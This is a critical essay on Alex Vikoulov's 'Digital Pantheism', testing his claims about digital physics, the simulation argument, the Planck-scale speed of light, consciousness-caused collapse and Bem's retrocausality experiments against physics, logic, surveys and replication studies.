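# Alex Vikoulov on digital physics, the simulation hypothesis and "Digital Pantheism"

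## Who Vikoulov is and the ideas he starts from

Alex M. Vikoulov is a Russian-American futurist and self-published author. He holds that the physical world is fundamentally information processing, and that this processing takes place in a universal mind that every conscious being is part of. He describes this mind as a superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) at the end of cosmic evolution, and calls it the Omega Singularity, or God. He calls this position Digital Pantheism.

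His training is in economics. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Alex M. Vikoulov*, he studied humanities at Tomsk State University, started work in 1990 as a statistical analyst at Incombank, ran an early Russian hedge fund and emigrated to the United States in 1994, aged 24. He took degrees in finance and economics at Armstrong University in 1999, then worked for Prudential Securities and the payment processor First Data. In 2013 and 2014 he was chief financial officer of an AI start-up, NeuroMama. He now runs Ecstadelic Media Group, the small California company that publishes his essays and books. The company names him as its founder and chief executive, but according to the Lifeboat profile he started there as creative director and became chief executive in January 2020.

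Vikoulov developed his position in a three-part essay. *Is God The Ultimate Computer?* (2017), dated 17 March, introduces digital physics. *The Omega Singularity Cosmological Model* (2017), dated 28 June, adds the idea of a mind at the end of evolution. The third part, dated 31 July, has the same title as the first and states the argument for Digital Pantheism. His main book, *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, followed in January 2019, with an expanded 525-page edition a year later. "Syntellect" is his word for a single planetary mind that people and machines form together. He released *Theology of Digital Physics* on 25 November 2019. The publisher's press release (2019) describes it as part of a series that adapts *The Syntellect Hypothesis* for general readers. The audiobook came out in September 2025. *SUPERALIGNMENT*, on how to make superintelligent AI share human goals, has a release date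 of 22 February 2026.

All three parts of the essays are dated 2017, but Vikoulov labels them as abridged extracts from *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, a book that appeared two years later. He has plainly edited them since, so any given sentence may have been written after 2017.

Praise for this work is easy to find, but most of it is on the publisher's own pages. The promotional copy there quotes the physicist Ediho Lokanga, who calls *The Syntellect Hypothesis* a masterpiece, and Zoltan Istvan, who founded the U.S. Transhumanist Party and calls it powerful. Antonin Tuynman, a chemist and patent examiner, wrote the forewords to both *The Syntellect Hypothesis* and *Theology of Digital Physics*. But Ecstadelic also publishes Tuynman's books, with forewords by Vikoulov, and Tuynman (2020) remarks in *Theology of Digital Physics* that the two men's philosophies have largely converged. A review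 by Oberon Zell is on Vikoulov's own site.

Vikoulov's books have received very little attention outside that circle. *Theology of Digital Physics* had five ratings and two reviews on Goodreads in January 2026, more than six years after its release. Searches of the web, arXiv, PubMed and Wikipedia turned up no independent reviews or scholarly discussion of his books. This doesn't show that his claims are wrong, but without a critical literature to draw on, the way to test them is to examine the ideas and physics he cites in support, which have had a great deal of scrutiny.

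### Digital physics

The German engineer Konrad Zuse, who built one of the first programmable computers, started this line of thought in 1967. In *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"), he proposed describing spatial relations digitally, extending the idea that physical quantities come in discrete steps. A book of the same name followed in 1969 and was translated into English in 1970. History of Information lists it as the first book on digital physics. According to Scientific American, some people suspected that Zuse had lost his mind. *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012) counts him as the first pancomputationalist, meaning the first person to hold that everything in nature computes.

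Zuse based the mechanism on the cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, all the cells update together, and a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from the states of its near neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) points out that there is therefore no action at a distance. A simple example is a single row of cells that hold 0 or 1, starting with a lone 1 in the middle. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise it becomes 0.

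```
tick 0:   0 0 0 1 0 0 0
tick 1:   0 0 1 0 1 0 0
tick 2:   0 1 0 0 0 1 0
tick 3:   1 0 1 0 1 0 1
```

On a wider row, the 1s form triangles nested inside larger triangles, although the rule depends only on a cell's two neighbours. The pattern widens by exactly one cell on each side per tick. Nothing in the system can travel faster than that, and Vikoulov explains the speed of light in much the same way.

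Zenil (2012), in *Introducing the Computable Universe*, credits the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin with founding the field. Fredkin suggested that a cellular automaton with fairly simple rules could be an exact model of the universe, not just an approximation to a continuous one. *The Computable Universe* (2018) expresses uncertainty about whether he means only that space, time and nature are finite and discrete, or something more. According to Vikoulov, Fredkin made little headway until 1970, when the mathematician John Conway unveiled the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose patterns mimic the growth of living things. Fredkin's interests extended beyond physics. Synytsia's critical analysis (2026) draws mainly on four of his philosophical texts, including "A New Cosmogony" (1993) and "On the Soul" (2000).

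Some cellular automata are universal, meaning that with the right starting pattern they can carry out any computation a digital computer can. *The Computable Universe* notes that whatever runs the automaton may therefore have a "physics" very different from the physics it generates. If the world is a computation, then, people inside it may have no way to tell what is doing the computing. Vikoulov proposes that it is a mind.

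The physicist John Archibald Wheeler gave the idea its slogan, "it from bit", in 1989, and brought it to prominence among physicists. Wheeler proposed that every "it", whether a particle, a field of force or space-time itself, owes its existence to bits, the answers to yes-or-no questions. Vikoulov presents Zuse, Fredkin and Wheeler as a single story, but he combines two ideas that a person can accept separately. He takes his computational machinery from Zuse and Fredkin, whose cellular automata run whether or not anyone observes them. The central place he gives to observers comes from Wheeler, whose bits are answers and so require something to ask the questions.

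Sympathetic physicists have also rejected parts of the programme. In *The universe as quantum computer* (2013), Seth Lloyd argues that the universe can compute, since people build computers out of pieces of it, but that it is not a giant cellular automaton. He says basic facts of quantum mechanics prevent a finite, non-quantum digital machine with purely local rules from reproducing what the universe does locally.

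*Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) made a blunter complaint, likening the computing universe to "a digital theology, where God is replaced by a computer". Ten years later Vikoulov put "Theology of Digital Physics" on a book cover, and he describes himself as a digital theologian.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Nothing in digital physics implies that somebody built the computation or is running it. For that thought Vikoulov turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of a paper that *Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2003, argues that at least one of three propositions must be true:

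1. Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", meaning before it has most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Posthuman civilisations hardly ever run simulations of their own history in any significant number.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The argument requires that a computer running the right program would be conscious, which Bostrom assumes, and that a very large amount of computing power is available. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations. At the upper figure, that computer would finish the simulation in about a ten-millionth of a second.

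The simulation needs so little computing power because the simulators compute only the brains and whatever those brains would notice, filling in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. Bostrom considers it infeasible to simulate the whole universe at the quantum level unless someone discovers radically new physics. Such a selective simulation is nearly the opposite of Zuse and Fredkin's picture, in which every cell of space updates at every tick. Evidence that nature is digital at the most fundamental level would therefore add little support to Bostrom's argument, which itself provides no evidence that nature is digital.

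The arithmetic is short. Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that reach the stage of running such simulations and do so, and let N be the average number that each of them runs. Suppose there are C civilisations, each with H people before the posthuman stage. Then C × H people live unsimulated lives, and p × C × N × H people live simulated ones. C and H cancel, and the fraction of all these people who are simulated is

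f = pN / (pN + 1)

If p = 0.001 and N = 1,000,000, then pN is 1,000 and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Almost everyone with experiences like ours would then be inside a simulation, even though only one civilisation in a thousand ever runs one. Bostrom says that since nobody can tell from the inside, each person should take the probability of being simulated to equal f.

Now leave N alone and lower p. At one in a million, f falls to a half. At one in a billion it is about 0.1%. With N enormous, the only escape from the simulation is a minute p, and p can be minute either because civilisations perish first or because the survivors do not care to run simulations. Those are the first two propositions. (The cancelling of H assumes that civilisations which run simulations had, beforehand, about as many people as those which do not. Bostrom and a co-author, M. Kulczycki, published a patch to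 the argument in 2011.)

The argument does not establish which of the three options is true, though popular retellings often lose this point. As Bostrom (2025) repeats in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, one can accept the argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, the claim that the world we experience is a simulation. He gives that hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, and thinks many people who find one of the three options obvious are overconfident. In his June 2017 essay, Vikoulov credits Bostrom's paper with winning an audience for the idea of a digital reality. He then quotes the journalist John Tierney, who thought that, on one reasonable assumption, it was "almost a mathematical certainty" that we live in someone else's simulation. That conclusion requires ruling out both extinction and lack of interest, and Bostrom rules out neither.

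Bostrom's simulators are not divine in any strict sense. They are natural beings, subject to the laws of nature at their own level of reality. They are not strictly omniscient or omnipotent, and they may well be finite. They are also separate from our world, as engineers are from a machine they have built, which conflicts with the pantheist view that God and the universe are the same.

### Pantheism and its neighbours

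Most believers in the monotheistic religions hold that God made the universe and is distinct from it. Pantheism is the view that God and the universe are identical. Panentheism is the view that the universe is within God, but God is more than the universe. If the universe vanished, God would remain whole on the first view, remain in part on the panentheist view, and cease to exist on the pantheist view.

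Vikoulov claims Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) as a forerunner, as pantheists usually do. In the *Ethics* Spinoza identified God with Nature. He held that there is one thing, that everything else is a way in which that thing exists, and that no creator stands outside it. (The Jewish congregation of Amsterdam excommunicated Spinoza in 1656, though Vikoulov writes that "the church" did.) Spinoza fits Vikoulov's view poorly in one respect, because the *Ethics* denies that nature has any goals, while Vikoulov's God is what evolution is heading towards.

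Vikoulov presents his July 2017 essay as a case for "pantheism (some might call it panentheism)". He writes that "God" and "existence" are synonyms, which is pantheism. He also writes that the universe is a conscious state in the mind of God, which fits panentheism better, since a mind is ordinarily more than any one of its states.

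## The claim that reality is computation

Vikoulov's argument that the universe exists inside a mind depends on his claim that the universe is a computation. In March 2017 he based that claim on three postulates: computation can describe everything, all things can compute, and all computation is one. By June he was calling them the axioms of pancomputationalism.

### The three postulates

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2002) gave the same three postulates in the same order in *God Is the Machine*, a Wired article published more than fourteen years earlier. Much of the wording is also nearly identical. Both men write that "physics is exactly the same as a simulation of physics", with no difference in kind, "just in degree of exactness" for Kelly and "just in degree of resolution" for Vikoulov. Their passages on Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and on Zuse and Fredkin, match almost sentence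 for sentence. Vikoulov does not name Kelly in the freely available text of his essay.

Kelly calls the first two ideas "suspicions", while Vikoulov calls them "premises" and later axioms. Kelly writes that computation takes in energy and information and puts out order, structure and "extropy" (roughly, the opposite of disorder). Vikoulov uses the same sentence but removes energy from the input and adds "mind" to the output. He gives no argument for either change, and his later conclusions depend on both.

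Vikoulov supports the first postulate by saying that people have already put every logical argument, scientific equation and printed book into digital notation, and now do the same with music and film. These examples show that people can digitise a great deal, but that is still far short of everything. He needs the version he quotes from the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch's claim is a serious but unproven conjecture about physics.

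For the second postulate, he points out that almost any material can serve as a computer. Kelly's best example is the engineer Danny Hillis, who built one out of Tinkertoys as a student in 1975. But Hillis had to assemble the pieces in a particular way, and a box of loose Tinkertoys doesn't compute anything. The claim that "Anything can be made into a computer" is well supported, but Vikoulov goes on to make a different claim, that "Everything in Nature computes".

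The third postulate comes from a real result. Brian Hayes writes in *Computational Creationism* (American Scientist, 1999) that, given unlimited memory and enough time, almost all computers can compute exactly the same functions and fail on the same uncomputable problems. A laptop and a phone can therefore run the same chess program, but they are still two machines playing two games. Vikoulov discusses this equivalence under the heading "All is one, one is all", but the mathematics does not imply that equivalent computers are one and the same.

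Kelly and Vikoulov also both write that Turing and Alonzo Church "proved a theorem" to this effect, and Vikoulov repeats the claim in a later essay. Turing did prove that a single universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine. The separate Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Because "what a person could work out" is an informal notion, the thesis has no proof in the ordinary sense.

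### Describing the world, being the world, running the world

Vikoulov equates physics with its simulation because, he says, particles exchange bits when they interact, and the laws of physics are the rules for processing those bits. A simulation that processes the same bits by the same rules would therefore be doing the same thing. This follows if the world is made of bits, but the argument starts from that assumption and so gives no reason to believe it.

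Vikoulov moves between three claims here without saying so: that computation can describe the world, that the world is a computation, and that somebody runs the computation. A weather model describes a storm, but that doesn't show that the storm is a program, let alone that a meteorologist is running it.

When Kelly raised the gap between describing and being with the physicist Frank Tipler, Tipler denied that there was one. If the universe acts like a computer in every way, he asked, what could it mean to say that it isn't one? That is a good question, but it applies only once somebody has a program that reproduces the universe in every way, and nobody has one. Stephen Wolfram, who is as committed to a computational universe as anyone, argues in *Why Does the Universe Exist?* that even an abstract rule that reproduced everything wouldn't explain why anything actually happens. He compares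 such a rule to 2 + 2 = 4, which is true whether or not anybody has objects to count.

Vikoulov's argument for "being" is in his June 2017 essay. He says that treating energy as a basic stuff tells us only how it behaves, while treating it as information also tells us what it is. Klee Irwin (2017) makes the same argument in very similar words in *The Code-Theoretic Axiom*, dated 3 March of that year. Irwin runs a private research group in Los Angeles, and Vikoulov lists him among the physicists who hold this view but does not credit him with the argument. Irwin also says, in a sentence Vikoulov leaves out, that we would still not know what information is made of or how it came to be. This removes most of the advantage of treating energy as information, since one unexplained thing has replaced another.

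Vikoulov then condenses the idea into a formula, I = E = mc². It cannot be right as it stands, because energy is measured in joules and a number of bits has no physical unit. Landauer's principle does link the two by setting the minimum energy that erasing one bit must release as heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But this minimum varies with temperature, so it is not a conversion rate between two forms of one substance.

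The leading digital physicists disagree about whether anyone is running the computation. Fredkin said that it runs on what he called the "Other", which might be another universe or another dimension, and he did not much care which. In Kelly's article, Deutsch says that the universe is a universal computer and "there is nothing outside of it". He reasons that a computation is the same whatever hardware it runs on, so studying the computation can tell us nothing about the hardware. If he is right, no discovery in digital physics could be evidence for a simulator. Wolfram (2020), in *What does your model say about the simulation argument?*, accepts that there is a definite rule behind everything that happens but thinks it unrealistic to attribute intentions to something beyond the universe.

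Vikoulov is uneasy about the word "simulation" and prefers "digital reality". "Simulation" suggests a contrast with something real, he says, but he thinks every reality is a stream of information that depends on an observer, so there is no such contrast. In a 2025 essay, extracted on the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Holographic Paradigm* page, he cites as an ally the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Reality+* (2022) that simulated worlds are genuine. Their reasons differ. To Chalmers, a simulated tree is real because it is an object made of bits, whereas Vikoulov holds that "conscious experience is what makes something real", so a tree that nobody experienced would not be real.

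### Pixels, ticks and the speed of light

In the July 2017 essay, Vikoulov presents as observable evidence ten categories and forty properties in which nature resembles a video game or virtual reality. They include the golden ratio, the curvature of space and the identical properties of all electrons. Such a resemblance is evidence only if it would be less likely in a world that was not digital, and for most of the list he doesn't try to show that. It is also hard to see what would have counted against his claim, since the list includes both nature's symmetry and a universe that arises from broken symmetry.

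Vikoulov's most exact example is the speed of light. He says that nothing travels faster because the network cannot transmit "anything faster than one pixel per cycle". The pixel is the Planck length, 1.616 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the cycle is the Planck time, 5.391 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Dividing the length by the time gives the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

It could not have been anything else, because physicists define the two quantities from three constants: ħ (which sets the scale of quantum effects), G (the strength of gravity) and c (the speed of light).

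Planck length = √(ħG/c³)

Planck time = √(ħG/c⁵)

Planck length ÷ Planck time = √(c⁵/c³) = √(c²) = c

The Planck length and Planck time are both defined using the speed of light, c, so dividing one by the other must give c. If gravity were four times as strong, both quantities would double and their ratio would still be c. Any length gives the same result when divided by the time light takes to cross it. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a universe with 30-centimetre pixels and one-nanosecond ticks would match the speed of light just as well.

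Video games don't have a speed limit of this kind either, since a programmer can move a character across the whole screen between two frames. Cellular automata do have one, but it can depend on direction. On a square grid where each cell can affect all eight cells around it, a signal gets 41% further along the diagonals than along the rows in the same number of ticks. Experiments with rotating microwave resonators have found no such dependence in the speed of light, down to about one part in 10¹⁸. A different rule could make signals spread evenly on large scales, but then the speed of light would not have to be one pixel per cycle.

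In *Digital Pantheism*, Vikoulov (2018) extends the idea to Einstein's time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. He suggests that speed uses up computing resources, so a fast traveller has less left over for time. But if speed and time simply shared a fixed total of resources, a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light would run at 40% of its normal rate, and it actually runs at 80%. Vikoulov doesn't offer a rule that would produce Einstein's factor, √(1 − v²/c²).

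None of this shows that spacetime is smooth. But Vikoulov overstates the case when he calls a smallest length "the current scientific view". Physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to matter at about the Planck length, but no experiment has found a smallest length there. Hayes reports Fredkin's suggestion that nobody sees the grid because its cells are Planck-sized, and calls the situation "a compelling absence of evidence".

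The one good way to look for grainy spacetime has been to time light from distant sources. In some models, high-energy light travels very slightly slower than low-energy light, and the delay builds up over billions of years. In the simplest version, the delay is roughly the travel time multiplied by the light's energy as a fraction of the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of 31 billion electronvolts from a gamma-ray burst about seven billion light years away. Its energy was about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the Planck energy and it travelled for some 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the expected delay is around half a second, or somewhat more when the expansion of the universe is included. The photon arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which tightly limits any such delay.

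The team at the LHAASO observatory in China studied the exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst of October 2022 and reported in 2024 that any delay proportional to the light's energy must be less than a tenth of the size just described. If the delay grows with the square of the energy instead, the limits are millions of times weaker, and some discrete models predict no delay at all. So the simplest kind of graininess appears to be ruled out, but others remain possible. These results don't really test Vikoulov's pixels, because he never says how light of different energies should cross them.

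### What Gödel and Turing rule out

In 2020 a reader commented under Vikoulov's June essay that the first postulate is "provably incorrect", and that a universe containing undecidable things cannot be a computer. The reader's first claim is right if "everything" includes mathematics.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable axioms and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Five years later Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so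 H cannot exist.

The second half of the comment does not follow. Conway's Game of Life is a tiny computational universe, and no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Any laptop can still run the game, because running it only requires computing the next step, while the undecidable question covers an unlimited number of steps.

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino published a more elaborate version of the objection. The forum reply *Computation Without a Simulator* lists its steps. Research on quantum gravity suggests that spacetime emerges from a deeper layer of information. A complete account of that layer would need a set of axioms, and by Gödel's theorem no such set can be both complete and consistent. A fully algorithmic theory of everything is therefore impossible, and reality requires what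 the physicists call "non-algorithmic understanding". They conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, because every simulation is algorithmic.

The weak step is inferring what the world can do from what a theory can prove. In the blog essay *Godel in the Machine*, morningstar-daemon (2025) argues that Deutsch's principle should remain the default until somebody finds a physical process that no computer could reproduce. This seems correct, and an unprovable statement of arithmetic is not such a process. The forum reply *Computation Without a Simulator* goes further. It argues that a computation containing observers would look to them exactly as our world looks to us, because these limits are normal for any system that cannot step outside itself. If so, the theorems do not undermine digital physics, though this version of it has no simulator.

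The idea of "non-algorithmic understanding" goes back to an argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that the mind is not a machine, because human mathematicians can see truths that no machine could prove. Many logicians reject this argument, including Wesley Wrigley. LSE's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* (2024) describes his case against Penrose. According to the philosopher Peter Koellner, Gödel did not claim that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanised.

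The more awkward objection is that Vikoulov contradicts himself in his July essay. He says that nature's finite set of states makes "all emergent levels subject to computability", but also that strong emergence, which he describes as a "non-computable macroscopic property", plays the most crucial role in evolution. If evolution depends on something no computer can produce, computation does not describe everything.

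### From information to mind

A materialist could accept most of this so far, since many people think the universe may be a computation without seeing anything mental about it. Vikoulov gets to idealism (the view that mind is fundamental and matter depends on it) in two sentences of *The Alpha Point vs the Omega Point*, an essay adapted from *Theology of Digital Physics*. He writes that information "requires consciousness to assign meaning to it". "In other words", he continues, the universal mind is the only basic thing there is.

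Vikoulov changes what he means by "information" over the course of his argument. He introduces it through Claude Shannon, whose 1948 theory measures information in bits. The measure depends on how many possibilities a signal distinguishes, not on what the signal means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats semantic information, which adds meaning and truthfulness, as a separate subject. By the time Vikoulov reaches the universal mind, he is using Irwin's definition of information, "meaning conveyed by symbolism". Meaning does have something to do with minds, but physicists who call information fundamental are talking about something much closer to Shannon's kind.

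Vikoulov says that a human genome holds 6 billion bits. It has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four chemical letters, and a choice among four is two bits. The calculation in his example doesn't involve a mind, and cells were copying and using DNA for billions of years before anybody knew what it was.

Irwin is more careful here. He allows that one can say the symbols "just are", with no mind behind them, and then gives his reasons for wanting more. Even if information did need a mind, it would take a further argument to show that there is only one such mind and that it is universal. Mueller (2024) puts the observer first in a more disciplined way in *Algorithmic Idealism*, since published in *Foundations of Physics*. He asks what an agent should expect to experience next, rather than what the world is like, and tries to answer mathematically.

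Vikoulov also brings mind into his account through quantum measurement. Quantum theory describes a particle as in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but a measurement always gives one result. Kelly wrote that the possibilities collapse to a single yes or no when somebody measures the particle. In Vikoulov's version of Kelly's sentence, they collapse "via the act of conscious observation".

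The standard test case is light passing through two slits. If nothing records which slit each photon goes through, bright and dark stripes build up on the screen. If something does, the stripes vanish. This is easy to read as an effect of somebody looking, but the Oxford physicist Vlatko Vedral, in *Physics Does Not Need Observers*, explains how to produce it with nobody looking at all. Give the light a different polarisation at each slit, and the polarisation carries the record. The brightness at each point on the screen is proportional to

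1 + s cos φ

where φ depends on the position and s measures how similar the two records are. With the same polarisation at both slits, s is 1 and the stripes are at full strength. With perpendicular polarisations, s is 0 and there are none. Whether anybody ever checks the polarisation makes no difference.

Air molecules and stray light do the same to everyday objects, almost instantly, and physicists call the process decoherence. Vikoulov objects that decoherence "doesn't solve the measurement problem", and here he has a point. It explains why the stripes disappear, but the equations still contain every possible outcome and do not pick one. His mistake is to think that only a conscious "chooser" can fill the gap. Vedral thinks all the outcomes happen, each in its own branch of reality. Other theories add hidden particle positions, or a physical collapse that occurs at random. None of these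 needs a mind. (In 2023 Vikoulov cited Vedral, on the nature of space and time, in an essay subtitled "How Physics Demands a Conscious Agent". Vedral says that if observers turn out to be fundamental, he would rather be a plumber.)

Vikoulov credits the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook account, with the idea that consciousness causes collapse. But Niels Bohr, its main author, gave the central role to the measuring apparatus, and the idea is usually traced to Eugene Wigner's 1961 paper. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Vikoulov's remark elsewhere that we can take a quantum state to be about our knowledge and not a direct description of reality. On that view, collapse happens when somebody learns a fact, and doesn't create the fact.

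Few physicists agree with Wigner. *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025 and found them badly divided on how to interpret quantum theory, with the most popular interpretation, Copenhagen, at 36%. They were less divided on the role of consciousness, and only 9% said that measurement requires a conscious observer. More than half thought it requires an observer, but not a conscious one.

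Vikoulov claims much more support among philosophers. "Today, most philosophers regard consciousness as fundamental", he wrote in June 2017, "an irreducible ground of existence itself". He gave no source. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, put a long list of questions to professional philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking world, and nearly 1,800 took part. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view:

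| Question | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is physical) | 52% |
| Mind | Non-physicalism | 32% |
| Consciousness | Dualism (mind and matter are both basic) | 22% |
| Consciousness | Panpsychism (mind is present throughout nature) | 8% |
| External world | Realism (it exists and we can know about it) | 80% |
| External world | Idealism | 7% |

Dualists and panpsychists, who both tend to treat consciousness as fundamental in some sense, together make up about 30%. But dualists think matter is basic too, so the share who would call consciousness the ground of existence must be smaller. Idealism, the closest match to Vikoulov's position, has 7%. It had 4% in the 2009 survey, the last one before he wrote.

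## The simulator as a future mind, and the argument for Digital Pantheism

Even if the universe were a computation in a mind, that wouldn't settle whose mind it was. In *The Alpha Point vs the Omega Point*, dated 12 December 2019, Vikoulov doesn't rule out aliens or our own descendants. But he assigns "a significantly higher probability" (he doesn't say how much higher) to the Omega Singularity, a mind at the end of cosmic evolution that has reached the maximum possible computing power and projects every possible timeline, including ours.

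His reasons for preferring it are weak. He objects that ordinary simulators lead to an infinite regress, with each world running inside a computer in the next world up. Yet in the same paragraph he mentions a base-level computer that nobody simulates, so the regress isn't infinite. He also calls his alternative "much more optimistic", which is no reason to think it more likely.

The idea of an end point comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose book *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in 1955, just after his death. Teilhard thought that evolution tends towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that minds will finally converge on an Omega Point, which he identified with God. He also held that Omega must already exist to draw the world towards it. Vikoulov keeps this idea, and a passage from *Theology of Digital Physics* on Goodreads compares the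 Omega Point to a "tractor beam" that pulls evolution forward.

In his 2025 essay on the Lifeboat Foundation site, Vikoulov writes that "the simulator is us", or more precisely a future Syntellect into which all conscious beings are merging. He had argued towards this in March 2018 with a thought experiment in which people digitise their minds and fuse them into one, which has distant memories of both you and me. He concludes that this mind is the future self of us both, and says the same logic applies to the Universal Mind. But the example relies on memories surviving, and most people who have ever lived died without uploading theirs. To include them, he would need something like Frank Tipler's proposal, which he reports with approval, that a future superintelligence could resurrect the dead from light they once emitted.

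Bostrom's argument can't support Vikoulov's simulator. It compares the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people, starting with people in an unsimulated world whose descendants build the computers. Vikoulov's universe has no unsimulated people, because the Omega Singularity grows out of the same universe that it simulates. The simulated share is therefore 100% by assumption. He could reply that a mind which projects every timeline runs a great many simulations, but that presupposes the mind, whereas Bostrom starts from what engineers could build with known physics.

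### The argument in steps

Vikoulov set out the Digital Pantheism Argument in his July 2017 essay. He labels three premises and leaves the reader to find the other steps. In order, they are:

1. Everything, including space and time, is information that nature processes.
2. Simple things organise themselves into larger wholes with new properties, as atoms form molecules, cells form animals and people form societies.
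3. Later moments help to cause earlier ones.
4. All the matter and energy in the universe could form a single conscious system.
5. Given enough time, whatever can happen will happen, so this universal mind will exist.
6. Because the future acts on the past, the universal mind helps create the universe that produces it.
7. The universe arises from the integration of information, so it is a conscious state, and conscious states exist only in minds.
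8. Therefore the universe is a state of God's mind, and we are parts of that mind.

One argument is that a mind evolves inside the universe and reaches back to create it. The other is that the universe must exist inside a mind because of what information is, whether or not anything ever evolves.

The second argument closely resembles one from Inspiring Philosophy, the YouTube channel of the Christian apologist Michael Jones. His "digital physics argument" holds that simulations can exist only in a computer or a mind, that the universe is a simulation, and that even a simulation on a computer must ultimately be in a mind. It concludes that the universe is a simulation in a mind, and that this mind is God. Vikoulov embeds two of the channel's other videos, on quantum measurement and on whether the universe came from nothing, and tags his essay "Digital Physics Argument for Pantheism". Jones's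 God exists from the start and doesn't have to evolve. His argument fails at the claim about computers. A weather simulation keeps running after everyone has gone home, so it isn't in its programmers' minds, even though their minds explain how it came to exist.

Vikoulov needs a different reason for putting the universe in a mind, and his phrase "information integration" suggests one. His tags also include Integrated Information Theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness is integrated information, roughly how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. The theory is serious, though very controversial, and it rules out what Vikoulov wants. According to Tononi, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious, so the universe as a whole and the people inside it can't both be conscious. Tononi also denies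 that an ordinary digital computer would become conscious by simulating a conscious brain.

### Is a universal mind inevitable?

The second premise brings back the conflict between a computable nature and a non-computable emergence. Vikoulov had a way to resolve it by March 2018, when he described emergence as "a perceptual or intellectual surprise" for an observer who sees only part of a larger pattern. The glider in Conway's Game of Life is a good example. It is a group of five live cells that reappears one square along the diagonal every four ticks. Players were surprised to find gliders, which aren't mentioned in the rules, but the rules fully determine what a glider does.

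That kind of emergence is compatible with computation, but it doesn't give the whole any powers beyond what its parts have. Vikoulov never commits to it. *Theology of Digital Physics* describes all natural processes as "thoroughly computable", while the essay he adapted from the same book refers to "largely non-computable combinatorics".

The examples of emergence are also local. Cells form an animal because they are close enough to exchange signals, and a universe-wide mind would need signals to cross the universe. In June 2017 Vikoulov wrote that there is "no upper limit" on how much of the universe can organise itself into conscious systems. In the 2019 version he is more cautious and writes that there is no known natural constraint. But the accelerating expansion of the universe is a known constraint. If the acceleration continues, light leaving a galaxy more than about 17 billion light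 years away today will never reach us. Most galaxies in the observable universe are already farther away than that.

Suppose, though, that a universal mind is possible. Vikoulov's next step is "Because it is possible, it is inevitable", and this is false even if time never ends. Say that the chance of such a mind forming is 1/4 in the first era, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance that it ever forms can't be more than the sum:

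1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2

If the eras are independent, the mind has about a 42% chance of ever forming, so it probably never will, even though it could form in any era. The principle does hold if the chance in each independent era stays above some fixed minimum, however small, but there's no reason to expect that in a universe that keeps thinning out and running down.

Vikoulov's principle also proves too much. It is possible that all life will die out for good before any universal mind forms. By the same principle, that outcome is inevitable too, but the two can't both happen in the same universe.

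### Experiments on the future causing the past

The most distinctive premise in the argument is retrocausality, causation that runs backward in time. In 2017 and 2019, Vikoulov said that the psychologist Daryl Bem had published "rigorous evidence" for it. In *Feeling the future*, Bem (2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of the experiments gave statistically significant results. In the first experiment, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after each guess. When the hidden picture was erotic, participants were right in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, or 48 more correct guesses than the 780 expected by chance.

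Other researchers soon tried to repeat the work. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists eight attempts to replicate *Feeling the future* in its atlas of replications. Seven failed and one had mixed results. Two papers reporting failures came out in 2012, five years before Vikoulov called the evidence rigorous. Bem and his colleagues later pooled 14 studies of the curtain experiment, with 863 participants, and found a small positive effect. Critics suspected that loose methods and unpublished failures explained the effect.

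Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to settle the matter for the curtain experiment. Before the study began, a panel of 15 believers in the effect and 14 sceptics, which included Bem, agreed on the design, and the team fixed its analysis. The team published the data as they came in. Across ten laboratories, 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. They made about 40 fewer correct guesses than expected by chance, whereas at Bem's rate they would have made about 1,160 more than expected by chance.

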